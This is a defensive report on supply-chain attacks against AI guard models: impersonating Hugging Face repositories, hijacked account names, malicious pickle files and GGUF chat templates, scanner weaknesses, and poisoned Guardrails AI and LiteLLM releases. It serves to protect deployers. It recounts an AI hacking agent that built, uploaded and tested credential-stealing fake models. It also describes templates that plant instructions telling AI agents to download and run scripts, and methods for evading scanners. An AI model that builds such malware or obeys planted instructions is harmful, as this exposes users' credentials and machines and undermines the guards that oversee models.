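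The Python script looked like an ordinary model loader and produced fake training output. On Windows, it downloaded and ran a program that collected saved browser passwords, session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, file-transfer logins and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the theft failed without an error message.

The fake topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is strong for the likes, because 504 of the 667 accounts had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, so it is unclear how many real people downloaded the repository and how many of them ran the script on Windows.

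Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April, thirteen days earlier. Those repositories were named after general-purpose models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The attackers may have moved on to Privacy Filter because it was new and popular. But a privacy filter is also a good disguise, because a team that tries one is likely to have unmasked personal data on the same machine.

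HiddenLayer also traced one of the servers involved to an earlier campaign on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. That campaign spread a remote-access program which, according to The Hacker News (2026), only the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox is known to use. One shared server is weak evidence, and HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns may be linked.

Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to treat the whole machine as compromised.

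Users could have avoided the fake by following the link in OpenAI's announcement, which leads to the `openai` account. The fake's instructions were the other warning sign. At its top level, OpenAI's *privacy-filter* contains 2.8 GB of safetensors weights, configuration and tokenizer files, and a signature, but no scripts. Its sample code loads the model with an ordinary transformers call and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. That setting could not have protected anyone from the fake, because people ran the script by hand, outside transformers. If a guard comes with a batch file, a deployer should ask why a model of a standard design would need one.

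### What popularity and age are worth

Like the fake Privacy Filter, other malicious repositories have collected impressive numbers. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that the firm Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026. Pluto found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. They posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on their own GPU servers. Anyone who loaded one with trust_remote_code enabled ran the attacker's program.

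The most popular repository in the campaign, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. It installed a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. By 28 October, the repository had 28,412 downloads, out of just over 32,000 for the campaign.

Pluto warns against counting each of those downloads as an infected server. A download counter records requests for files, including those from automated tests, mirrors and restarting servers. The other evidence Pluto found suggests that the attacker's gains were modest. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Nine machines, probably from one cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

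After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave of the campaign, but the attacker put up 19 more repositories within days. When Antipov's report appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy was still available under another account.

A download count can't establish who a publisher is. It may help a deployer choose between two guards whose publishers it has already confirmed, since more people have had the chance to notice a widely used model's faults. Steady use over many months is better evidence than one day's peak. Likes are easier to fake than downloads, since anyone with a few hundred accounts can supply them. The trending list is the weakest evidence because it favors recent activity, and an attacker can manufacture a burst of that.

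Age is more useful, provided the check covers the account and not just the repository. The genuine Privacy Filter was only weeks old when the fake appeared, so anyone who rejected new repositories would have rejected both. OpenAI's account, however, had a long record of other releases. An account with a clean record can still become unsafe. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes one that published models first and made them harmful later.

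### An AI agent that published fake models

On 24 November 2026, a new account named hfusr5488184 uploaded what it called a tuned version of Llama 3.2. The upload had no working weights, and its files held a program that stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded the model with repository code allowed. The attacker had also hidden the program in the weight files as a second way to attack machines.

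The security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent, an offensive hacking tool called ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the fake on its own machine. The program worked and published the agent's own API key, database password and task list on Hugging Face. The leak showed JFrog that the agent was also running a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

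Five hours later the account returned with a fake Mistral model under the name akashdutta1030, which looks much more like a person's name. The model had no weight files, and its Hugging Face page showed no warning about it. By the end of the day, Hugging Face had disabled the account's 13 repositories. Two were lures, nine were tests, and the names of the other two suggest that they were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the program had reported back from a real victim.

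This is a small case, but it casts more doubt on some defences than on others. A list of known bad accounts does little to stop a publisher that can rename itself in an afternoon, or an agent that can prepare the next fake with little human effort. A link from the real publisher's own website is as hard to forge as before. A deployer who wanted Llama 3.2 and started from Meta's website would never have come across hfusr5488184.

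File sizes would also have exposed these fakes. A repository presented as a language model but containing no weight files, like the fake Mistral and `qwen2-tiny`, deserves no further attention. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an earlier fake from March 2026 whose configuration file specified a model with 24 layers. That model would need roughly a gigabyte of weights, but the weight file was 10.2 KB. People still downloaded the fake 108 times in three days. Checking file sizes takes seconds and catches crude fakes, but it does not help when an attacker copies the real weights and adds a malicious file.

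### How common imitation is

In 2025 researchers at two Chinese universities published the first large study of imitation names on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and flagged 1,574 as potentially malicious imitations. About 164 of those (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful features. The researchers also flagged 625 datasets and 302 organisations. In a sample of the datasets, 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation. About 15 of the organisations (4.8%) showed clear malicious intent.

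The 1,574 models are thus only suspects, about 0.15% of those examined. Many may be harmless, because volunteers who post a compressed or retrained copy usually keep the original's name. But a comparison with the 100 most downloaded models could easily miss fake guard models, because few guards are that popular. A search for misspellings might not have caught the fake Privacy Filter either, because it had the real model's exact name under a different account.

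*TypoSmart* (2025), a system for detecting imitation names with few false alarms, covers Hugging Face and five registries of ordinary software packages. Detection is difficult for a registry, which has to judge whether any of a million names looks too much like another. A deployer has an easier task because it knows which few models it wants. It can copy each model's full name from the publisher's site once and have its software reject any name that doesn't match exactly.

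### Names that change hands

An exact match on a repository's name doesn't prove who published it, because a Hugging Face account name can pass to a new owner. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in September 2025 that when someone deletes an account, its name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, recreate the old models' names and upload new files. Programs that still use the old name will load the new owner's files.

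How soon a deployer would notice that a stranger had taken over the publisher's account name depends on how the publisher left. If the publisher deleted the account along with its models, programs that download the model fail, and somebody has to investigate. If the publisher moved the models to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Downloads keep working, so deployers have little reason to update the name. If a stranger later registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and programs load the stranger's version without an interruption to alert the deployer.

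Unit 42 showed that attackers could exploit abandoned Hugging Face account names through two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with the same name as the listed one. When they deployed the model through the service, they gained access to the machine running it. On Vertex AI, that machine was a container with limited reach. On Azure AI Foundry, they had the permissions of the endpoint that served the model, which gave them a foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They removed the harmful code afterwards.

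Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Unit 42 itself carried out the re-registrations it documents, so they show that the attack is possible but not that criminals have used it.

Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment. In its September report, Unit 42 still described the underlying risk as unsolved. A deployer that gets its guard models from a cloud catalogue should not assume that the cloud company has checked who currently owns each name.

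Re-registration also undermines the advice to follow the publisher's link. A paper from 2023 may point to an account that its authors have since deleted and a stranger has re-registered. Before relying on an old link, a deployer can check that the repository's history goes back at least as far as the paper. The new owner can forge commit dates, however, so writing to the researchers is worthwhile for an important guard.

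A deployer can quickly check the guards it already uses by opening the hub page for every model name in its code. If the page redirects to a different account, the model has moved, and the code should use the new name. If the account no longer exists, the deployer should stop downloading from it. Unit 42 recommends searching default settings, comments and documentation as well, because forgotten names turn up there and people copy them.

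Pinning the guard to an exact commit protects well against a stranger who recreates the repository with new files. The stranger can't reproduce the old commit's identifier, so the download fails instead of loading the altered version. Storing a copy of the guard is safer still, because the deployer can keep using it if the original disappears.

### Allow-lists of publishers

A company with many engineers can't rely on each of them to make these checks, but it can have its software block publishers that aren't on an approved list. Exoscale, a European cloud provider, does this for models run on its Dedicated Inference service. Its *Trusted model providers* lists 19 Hugging Face accounts whose repository code may run there, including those of Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Qwen. Customers can ask Exoscale to review another publisher for security, licensing and compatibility.

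This policy affects guards unevenly. Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from an approved publisher, although Exoscale warns that some models need extra packages that its service lacks. The publishers of PIGuard and RavenGuard are not approved, so users of those guards would have to request approval. NVIDIA is approved but Snowflake is not, so the Snowflake embedding model behind NVIDIA's jailbreak detector could not run its custom code on the service. A list that favours large companies is easy to defend, but small research groups produce many of the specialised guards. If reviews take too long, engineers may be tempted to bypass them by copying a guard's files into an account that already has approval.

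Exoscale's rule would have stopped the fake Qwen2 and Mistral models from running their repository code, because they depended on trust_remote_code and came from unapproved accounts. It would not have protected someone who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter to an office computer and ran the script. To prevent that, a company must also control downloads, for example by having staff fetch models only from an internal store of approved copies. The check must also cover any second repository from which a configuration file fetches code. Otherwise, a repository from an approved account can bring in files from an unreviewed account.

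The main weakness of an allow-list is that it approves everything an account will ever post, so an attacker who hijacks an approved account bypasses it. Something similar has happened with ordinary software. NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* reports three malicious releases of Xinference, published under its own name on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Xinference is one of the programs whose users the fake Qwen2 models were aimed at. It had been downloaded more than 680,000 times, and a reasonable list of trusted packages might have included it.

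An intruder inside the hub could alter every publisher's models at once. If the intruder in Hugging Face's July 2026 breach had altered public models, account names and badges would have looked the same. A signature made with a key that the publisher keeps outside the hub is separate evidence of origin.

A narrower list removes much of the risk from hijacked accounts. Instead of approving Qwen, for example, a deployer can approve one Qwen3Guard repository at one commit, after reading the code in it. A hijacker's new upload then stays out of the deployer's systems until someone there approves it. The deployer has to review the code again whenever the publisher releases an update, including security fixes. For a company that runs two or three guards, this takes a few hours a year. A cloud provider with thousands of customers and models could hardly do the same, which is probably why Exoscale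 approves whole accounts.

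## Checking the weight files, and what scanners miss

A deployer that trusts a guard's publisher still has to open the weight files. Nobody can review billions of numbers as they would a short Python file, so the check mainly covers the file format, which determines whether opening the file can run code. Hugging Face and several security companies also scan model files for malicious content. Their scanners catch many crude attacks, but researchers keep finding ways to evade them.

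### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle files contain instructions because the format can save almost any Python object, and some objects can't be rebuilt from a list of values alone. Hugging Face points to two kinds of instruction that matter for security, one that imports a function by name and one that calls it with arguments stored in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild its tables of weights. A malicious file can use them to name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python calls it in the same way.

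The attacker doesn't have to put a whole program in the file, because Python already comes with functions that run commands. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about this to 2011. The Python tool pickletools can list a file's instructions without running them, and Hugging Face uses it to inspect uploads.

Pickle has survived because it is convenient and PyTorch uses it by default. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model and 21% offered no other format. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

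Large language models now mostly come as safetensors, but their repositories often still contain pickle files. Some publishers keep older pickle weights as a backup. Kellas and colleagues found retrained copies of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that included a pickle file of training settings. A guard with safetensors weights needs neither kind of file. A deployer copying the repository should leave them out so that no program can load them.

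### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler is a safer way to open pickle files. It allows only a short list of functions needed to load ordinary weights, and stops with an error if the file refers to any other. PyTorch added it in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6.

The restricted loader also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would not open. Some libraries deal with this by turning the protection off. One is flair, a text-analysis library whose models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. A deployer can search a guard's loading code for `weights_only=False`, a setting that means opening the weights can run any code the file calls for.

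Security researchers disagree about how far to rely on restricted loading. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) object that the loader still opens a file that may be harmful, so an attack that gets past the restrictions runs immediately, whereas a scanner only reads the file. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, but they knew of no attack that had done so. A deployer can scan a pickle file first and then open it with the restricted loader.

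### Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format. However, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) points out that safetensors cannot store a model's design. A guard with safe weight files can therefore still need the publisher's repository code.

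ONNX does store the model's design, and opening the file doesn't run Python, but an attacker can still alter the mathematical operations that make up the design. JFrog (2025) warns of ONNX models with hidden backdoors that manipulate results when the model runs. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this kind. Casey and colleagues class ONNX as unsafe, but their demonstration also required the attacker to get the victim to run something outside the model.

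GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, stores the weights, settings and chat template in one file. JFrog lists GGUF among the formats that can run code when a model is used, while Kellas and colleagues say it has no known dangerous operations. The template probably explains the difference. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* attributes the danger to programs that process the template outside a sandbox, as SGLang's document-ranking function did. Düzgün notes that llama.cpp and similar programs use a restricted template engine that doesn't use Python, so the known ways of breaking out of a template don't work there.

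| Format | What can run | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, ordinary loading | Any function that Python can import | The file can take over the machine |
| Pickle, restricted loader | Functions on PyTorch's permitted list | An attacker might find a harmful combination of permitted functions |
| Safetensors | Nothing in the file | Someone may have altered the weights, or the template in a separate file |
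| ONNX | Standard mathematical operations, when the model runs | Altered operations can change the results |
| GGUF | The chat template, when a program formats a message | The template can add hidden instructions, or run code if the program has no sandbox |

Safetensors is the best choice for a guard when the publisher offers it.

### Hugging Face's scanning programme

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Hugging Face says doesn't cover pickle attacks. Another uses picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face helps develop, to list the functions that a pickle file imports and highlight any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also lists scanners from Protect AI, which joined in October 2024, and JFrog, which joined in March 2025.

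Hugging Face shows the scan results as a label on the model's page. When JFrog described the system in 2024, in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, an "unsafe" label did not block downloads. If a server fetches its guard model automatically, nobody sees the label, so the deployer has to check the page or scan the files again. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user.

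Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that, by 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags anything that can run code, whatever its purpose, so these numbers don't show that malicious models on the hub have become a bigger problem, although The Next Web (2026) includes them in its evidence for that claim.

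Most warnings are false alarms. JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of their pickle files and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. Ohayon and colleagues put the share of false alarms at about 98%. A frequent cause is `getattr`, a basic Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can misuse it, but many image-recognition models need it. JFrog was promoting its own scanner when it published the 96% figure, but its explanation is convincing and matches what Ohayon and colleagues describe.

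People learn to ignore the labels when so many are false alarms. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" for a different reason, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. If a guard's pickle file has a warning and the same repository also has a safetensors file, using the safetensors file is easier than investigating the warning.

### Malicious pickle files since 2024

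In 2024 JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful content, after removing false alarms, and most were PyTorch models. One, from a new account called baller423, gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded it.

It is less clear whether these were criminal attacks. The address that baller423's model contacted belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a very similar model from a second account told people not to download it. JFrog let the model connect from an isolated machine holding fake secrets. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command. JFrog suspected that researchers were behind both models, but users reported another model from the second account as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

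In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Both models would have opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that in the hub's scans, Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV found no problem, and picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle.

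Picklescan processed the files differently from Python, so it did not report functions that Python would have called. ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to handle such files. The models had probably done little damage. PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than an attack. A program that accepted only safetensors would have rejected both models.

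CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reports that researchers at Wiz, Checkmarx and other companies had also found ways to abuse pickle files on open platforms. The problem persisted a year later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that when a researcher found the fake model in March 2026, every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not finished. Deployers should treat a file as unscanned until its scan finishes.

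### Harmful chat templates in GGUF files

By late 2026, attackers were also using GGUF, a format that runs no code when a program opens it. On 26 November, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, people had downloaded the models 2,428 times.

The account Mir2k had posted two of the five. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models, but each of their GGUF files also held a Windows program in a part of the file that loaders ignore. The safetensors format would have prevented this because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra data.

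At first both chat templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced them, and the models began every answer with a command. Anyone who ran the command in Windows would start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Someone who had downloaded a model a day earlier had the hidden program but not the template that added the command.

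The other account, timdedid, posted three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for people interested in security. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could only work if the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the rest of the attack.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on these files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories, after the download count had reached 2,807. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has its own public model library. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of timdedid's models still there on 29 November, with 173 downloads and a SHA-256 hash that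 matched the malicious file's.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already described harmful GGUF templates in July 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, the company had reported the problem a month earlier to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models.

The Mir2k attack would probably fail against a guard, because a guard's output normally goes to another program, not to a person who could copy the command. But a similar template could contain an instruction to label everything safe, and a scanner that looks for code would find none.

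Someone therefore has to read the template. Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make the hub display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so the reviewer should read the template in the file the deployer will use. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the program a reviewed template from a separate file and ignoring the one inside the GGUF. Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a free tool that checks a GGUF file's template and looks for hidden data without running anything. It can then rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. Templates for guards in safetensors format also need to be read, since a template in a separate file can do the same harm.

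### How rare harmful GGUF models are

Faisal reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. The five malicious ones make up 0.0022% of these, or about one in 45,000. The risk is probably lower for a guard model from a confirmed publisher, because all five were "uncensored" or hacking-themed copies of other organisations' models.

But the rate covers only what was online on one day. Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from JFrog's AI-agent case two days earlier, for example. Timing also affected what a scan could find. A template-only scan on 25 November would have passed both Mir2k models. A scan of public Hugging Face repositories also could not find the copy on Ollama or anything in a private repository.

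The count also depends on what the researcher considers malicious. *Canary*, another scan of GGUF templates on Hugging Face, found 24 malicious ones in 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700, which is almost six times Düzgün's rate. *Canary* looked for any template that secretly changes a model's behaviour, including by suppressing content. Its page has no date, so the two scans may also have covered different files. The broader definition is more useful for a guard, because a template that suppresses some of the guard's warnings does serious harm without installing anything.

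Neither scan would have caught a guard whose weights someone had altered to change its verdicts.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Picklescan and ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, check which functions a pickle file uses and flag the file if any are on a list of forbidden functions. They miss any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* points out that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

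The alternative is to allow only listed functions, as PyTorch's restricted loader does. This is practical because most models need only a few functions. Trail of Bits looked at pickle files from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found the same few imports in most of them.

A list of permitted functions fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones. If a harmless function is missing from the permitted list, a good model fails to load, somebody complains, and deployers can fix the mistake. But an attacker's file that uses a dangerous function missing from the forbidden list loads unnoticed, and its code may have run by the time deployers learn of the omission.

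A list of permitted functions only helps if the functions on it are safe. Trail of Bits permits a function only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import further objects, or open another saved file. Deployers can add exceptions for models that need them, but each exception should meet the same standard. An engineer who adds any function named in an error message, just to get a guard working, could undo the protection.

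Restricted loaders also avoid the problem behind nullifAI. They apply the list as Python reads the file, so there is no separate scanner that might read it differently.

### How well the tools performed

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. One was their own, PickleBall, which analyses each library's source code to list the functions a genuine model for that library could need, then blocks all others while the model loads. Generating a list took a median of 14 seconds.

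| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load and looks for forbidden operations | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of permitted functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

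The results fit the argument for permitted lists. Both tools that use them stopped all 84 malicious models, but they also rejected many good ones. A tool that misses 2% of attacks could easily get the same result, so the test does not prove that these tools would never miss any. Earlier scanners had also discovered almost all of these malicious models on Hugging Face, so the test contained few attacks that are hard for scanners to detect.

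The restricted loader's high rejection rate looks less worrying for guards. All 95 harmless models it rejected came from four libraries, which mostly handle images and speech. It opened all 157 models from the other 12 libraries, including 76 from sentence_transformers, a widely used text library. A guard that classifies text has a good chance of loading unless it uses flair. PickleBall would help with flair models, since it opened 17 of 18 and the restricted loader opened none.

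Trail of Bits reports better figures for its own tool, Fickling, which uses an allowlist built from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In the company's test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy because Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself by inserting harmful instructions into clean ones, and the clean files came from Hugging Face, like those used to build the list.

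Ohayon and colleagues got much worse results from Fickling, which caught 57% of the malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. But they describe it as giving rule-based warnings, so they may have tested its older analysis and not the permitted list. Deployers who want the protection that Trail of Bits measured have to turn on the permitted list with one line of code at the start of a program.

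SafePickle, Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, counts how often each type of instruction occurs in a pickle file and uses machine learning to judge whether the mixture looks malicious. It doesn't use a list of functions. They collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the scanner on some and tested it on the rest. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones. These percentages suggest that the test included only 16 malicious files, of which the scanner missed two.

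The scanner did less well on unfamiliar files. On the PickleBall collection, it caught 93.0% of malicious files but wrongly flagged 39.2% of harmless ones. Picklescan caught 97.2% of the malicious files and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones.

Ohayon and colleagues present SafePickle as better than existing scanners, but their comparison of F1 scores is unfair. On their own files, SafePickle's 90% matches an average over malicious and harmless files, while Picklescan's 19% counts only the malicious class. Scored on the malicious class alone, SafePickle would have reached about 82%, which is still far ahead. On the PickleBall files, Picklescan scored 87% and SafePickle's published score is 81%. If that test used the whole collection, SafePickle's reported detection and false-alarm rates imply a score of about 59% instead.

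SafePickle recognised all nine test files that the researchers had recreated from published work on evading scanners, and it takes less than a millisecond per file. But its code is proprietary, so a deployer can't simply install it, and the researchers haven't yet tested it against an attacker who imitates the instruction mix of a harmless file.

The false-alarm rates of existing tools vary just as much between studies. ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless models when Kellas and colleagues tested it, but 100% when Ohayon and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection. The two teams must have used different versions or counted alarms differently. A deployer should try a scanner on a few dozen models it already uses before relying on a published rate.

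*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 routes by which five common machine-learning frameworks can end up opening a pickle file. Existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. The researchers also collected 133 functions that an attacker could exploit, and the best scanner missed 89% of those.

Liu and colleagues were deliberately looking for gaps, so these percentages don't mean that scanners miss 89% of real malware. Kellas and colleagues measured performance mostly against attacks that people had already caught, while Liu and colleagues measured it against a skilled attacker who studies the scanner first. Working bypasses are now public. Liu and colleagues reported theirs to the affected companies and received $12,000 in rewards, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

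### What a clean scan tells a deployer

A clean result lowers the risk by an amount that depends on the attacker. Suppose one pickle file in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner performs as ModelScan did for Kellas and colleagues. Out of a million files, it would catch about 89 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 63,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 700 would be real. A file that passed would have about a one in 87,000 chance of being malicious, which is a worthwhile improvement for a check that takes almost no effort.

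If attackers used the functions that Liu and colleagues found, and the scanner missed 89% of them, the risk for a file that passed would be about one in 10,500, assuming the same false-alarm rate. That is hardly better than before the scan. A company that a capable attacker might target should therefore give a clean result very little weight.

If a file passes a scan, a deployer can reasonably conclude that it contained nothing the scanner recognised that day, but can't conclude the same about a file the publisher uploads later. Pickle scans also don't check the chat template, and tests by Siddiq and colleagues suggest that they probably don't check the repository code either.

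A pickle scan has almost nothing to find in a guard that comes as safetensors, has no repository code and uses a template that someone has read. When a guard comes only as a pickle file, a clean scan is not enough to justify opening it on a production server. The deployer can instead open the file with PyTorch's restricted loader on a machine that holds nothing valuable, save the weights as safetensors, and use only that copy.

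## Controlling the packages a guard installs

A guard needs other Python packages to run, and these can bring unreviewed code into a deployer's systems even if the guard has safetensors weights, no repository code and a reviewed template. In 2026 attackers published malicious releases of two packages that companies use to run guards, Guardrails AI and LiteLLM. The releases appeared under the projects' real names, so checking the publisher would not have stopped a deployer from installing them.

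### One guard, many packages

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python framework that runs checks, called validators, on a language model's input and output. Some validators are simple rules and others call guard models such as Llama Guard. According to DepScope, a service that publishes data about software packages, version 0.10.0 of the framework lists 55 dependencies, of which 27 are always installed and 28 are for optional features. These counts include only direct dependencies, and many of the 27 have dependencies of their own.

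Guardrails AI accepts a range of versions for each of the 27 packages. For example, it accepts any version of the requests package from 2.31.0 up to, but not including, 3. The installer (usually pip or uv) normally picks the newest version in the range. Two installations a day apart can therefore contain different code, even if nobody has changed the guard.

One of the 27 is LiteLLM, which is a library as well as a gateway. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and checked which of them would have accepted the malicious versions that appeared in March 2026:

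| Versions of LiteLLM the package accepts | Packages | Malicious versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| Up to a limit that is too high, such as "below 2.0" | 383 (16%) | Yes |
| Up to a limit that excludes 1.82 | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 (9%) | No |

FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages it counted would have allowed a malicious version of LiteLLM to be installed. The real number of exposed packages was higher, because the count included only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly, not those that depend on it through another package.

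### The malicious release of Guardrails AI

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai on PyPI. According to the maintainers' notice, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. The incident is recorded as CVE-2026-45758.

The maintainers also published a longer advisory, which the security company Gurucul summarises in *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*. The attacker stole a Guardrails AI employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the credentials for publishing packages, which the attacker used to upload version 0.10.1.

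Gurucul compared the release with 0.10.0 and found about 15 new lines, all in one file that Python runs whenever a program imports the package. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran a second program. It was named after the transformers library, so it would not have looked out of place on a machine that runs AI models. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the program stole credentials, tried to stay on the machine, and spread to every package it could reach.

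Someone who installed 0.10.1 but never started the guard would not have run this code. The maintainers still told everyone who had installed it to treat the machine as potentially compromised. They reported that the malicious version had sent no requests to their servers and that they had no evidence of user data leaking through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the malware communicated with other servers.

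The number of victims was probably small. DepScope lists about 54,000 downloads of the package a week, or roughly 650 in an average two hours, and some of those would have been older versions.

According to the notice, the people affected were those who installed the package on 11 May. But 6 p.m. Pacific time was 1 a.m. on 12 May in UTC, the time zone many servers use for their logs. A deployer who searched such logs only for 11 May would have missed every affected installation.

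Official warnings came after the researchers had found the problem. OSV's malware entry appeared at 05:49 UTC, almost five hours after the release. GitHub's reviewed notice followed on 19 May, and NVD (2026) received the CVE entry on 5 June. A company relying on CVE alerts would have learned of the problem more than three weeks late.

### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

Guardrails AI was one of many victims that day. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The other PyPI package was mistralai, which programs use to call models from the French company Mistral. The npm packages included 42 from TanStack, which makes tools for web applications, and 65 from the automation company UiPath.

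OSV attributes the Guardrails AI release to a group called TeamPCP and the "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign. The mix of victims suggests that the attackers compromised whatever packages their stolen credentials could reach. There is no sign that they singled out Guardrails AI for being a safety tool.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), written about earlier attacks, explains how this kind of malware spreads. Attackers put it into packages that people already use, whereas most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Once installed, the malware collects publishing credentials from developers' machines, and the attackers use those to infect more packages.

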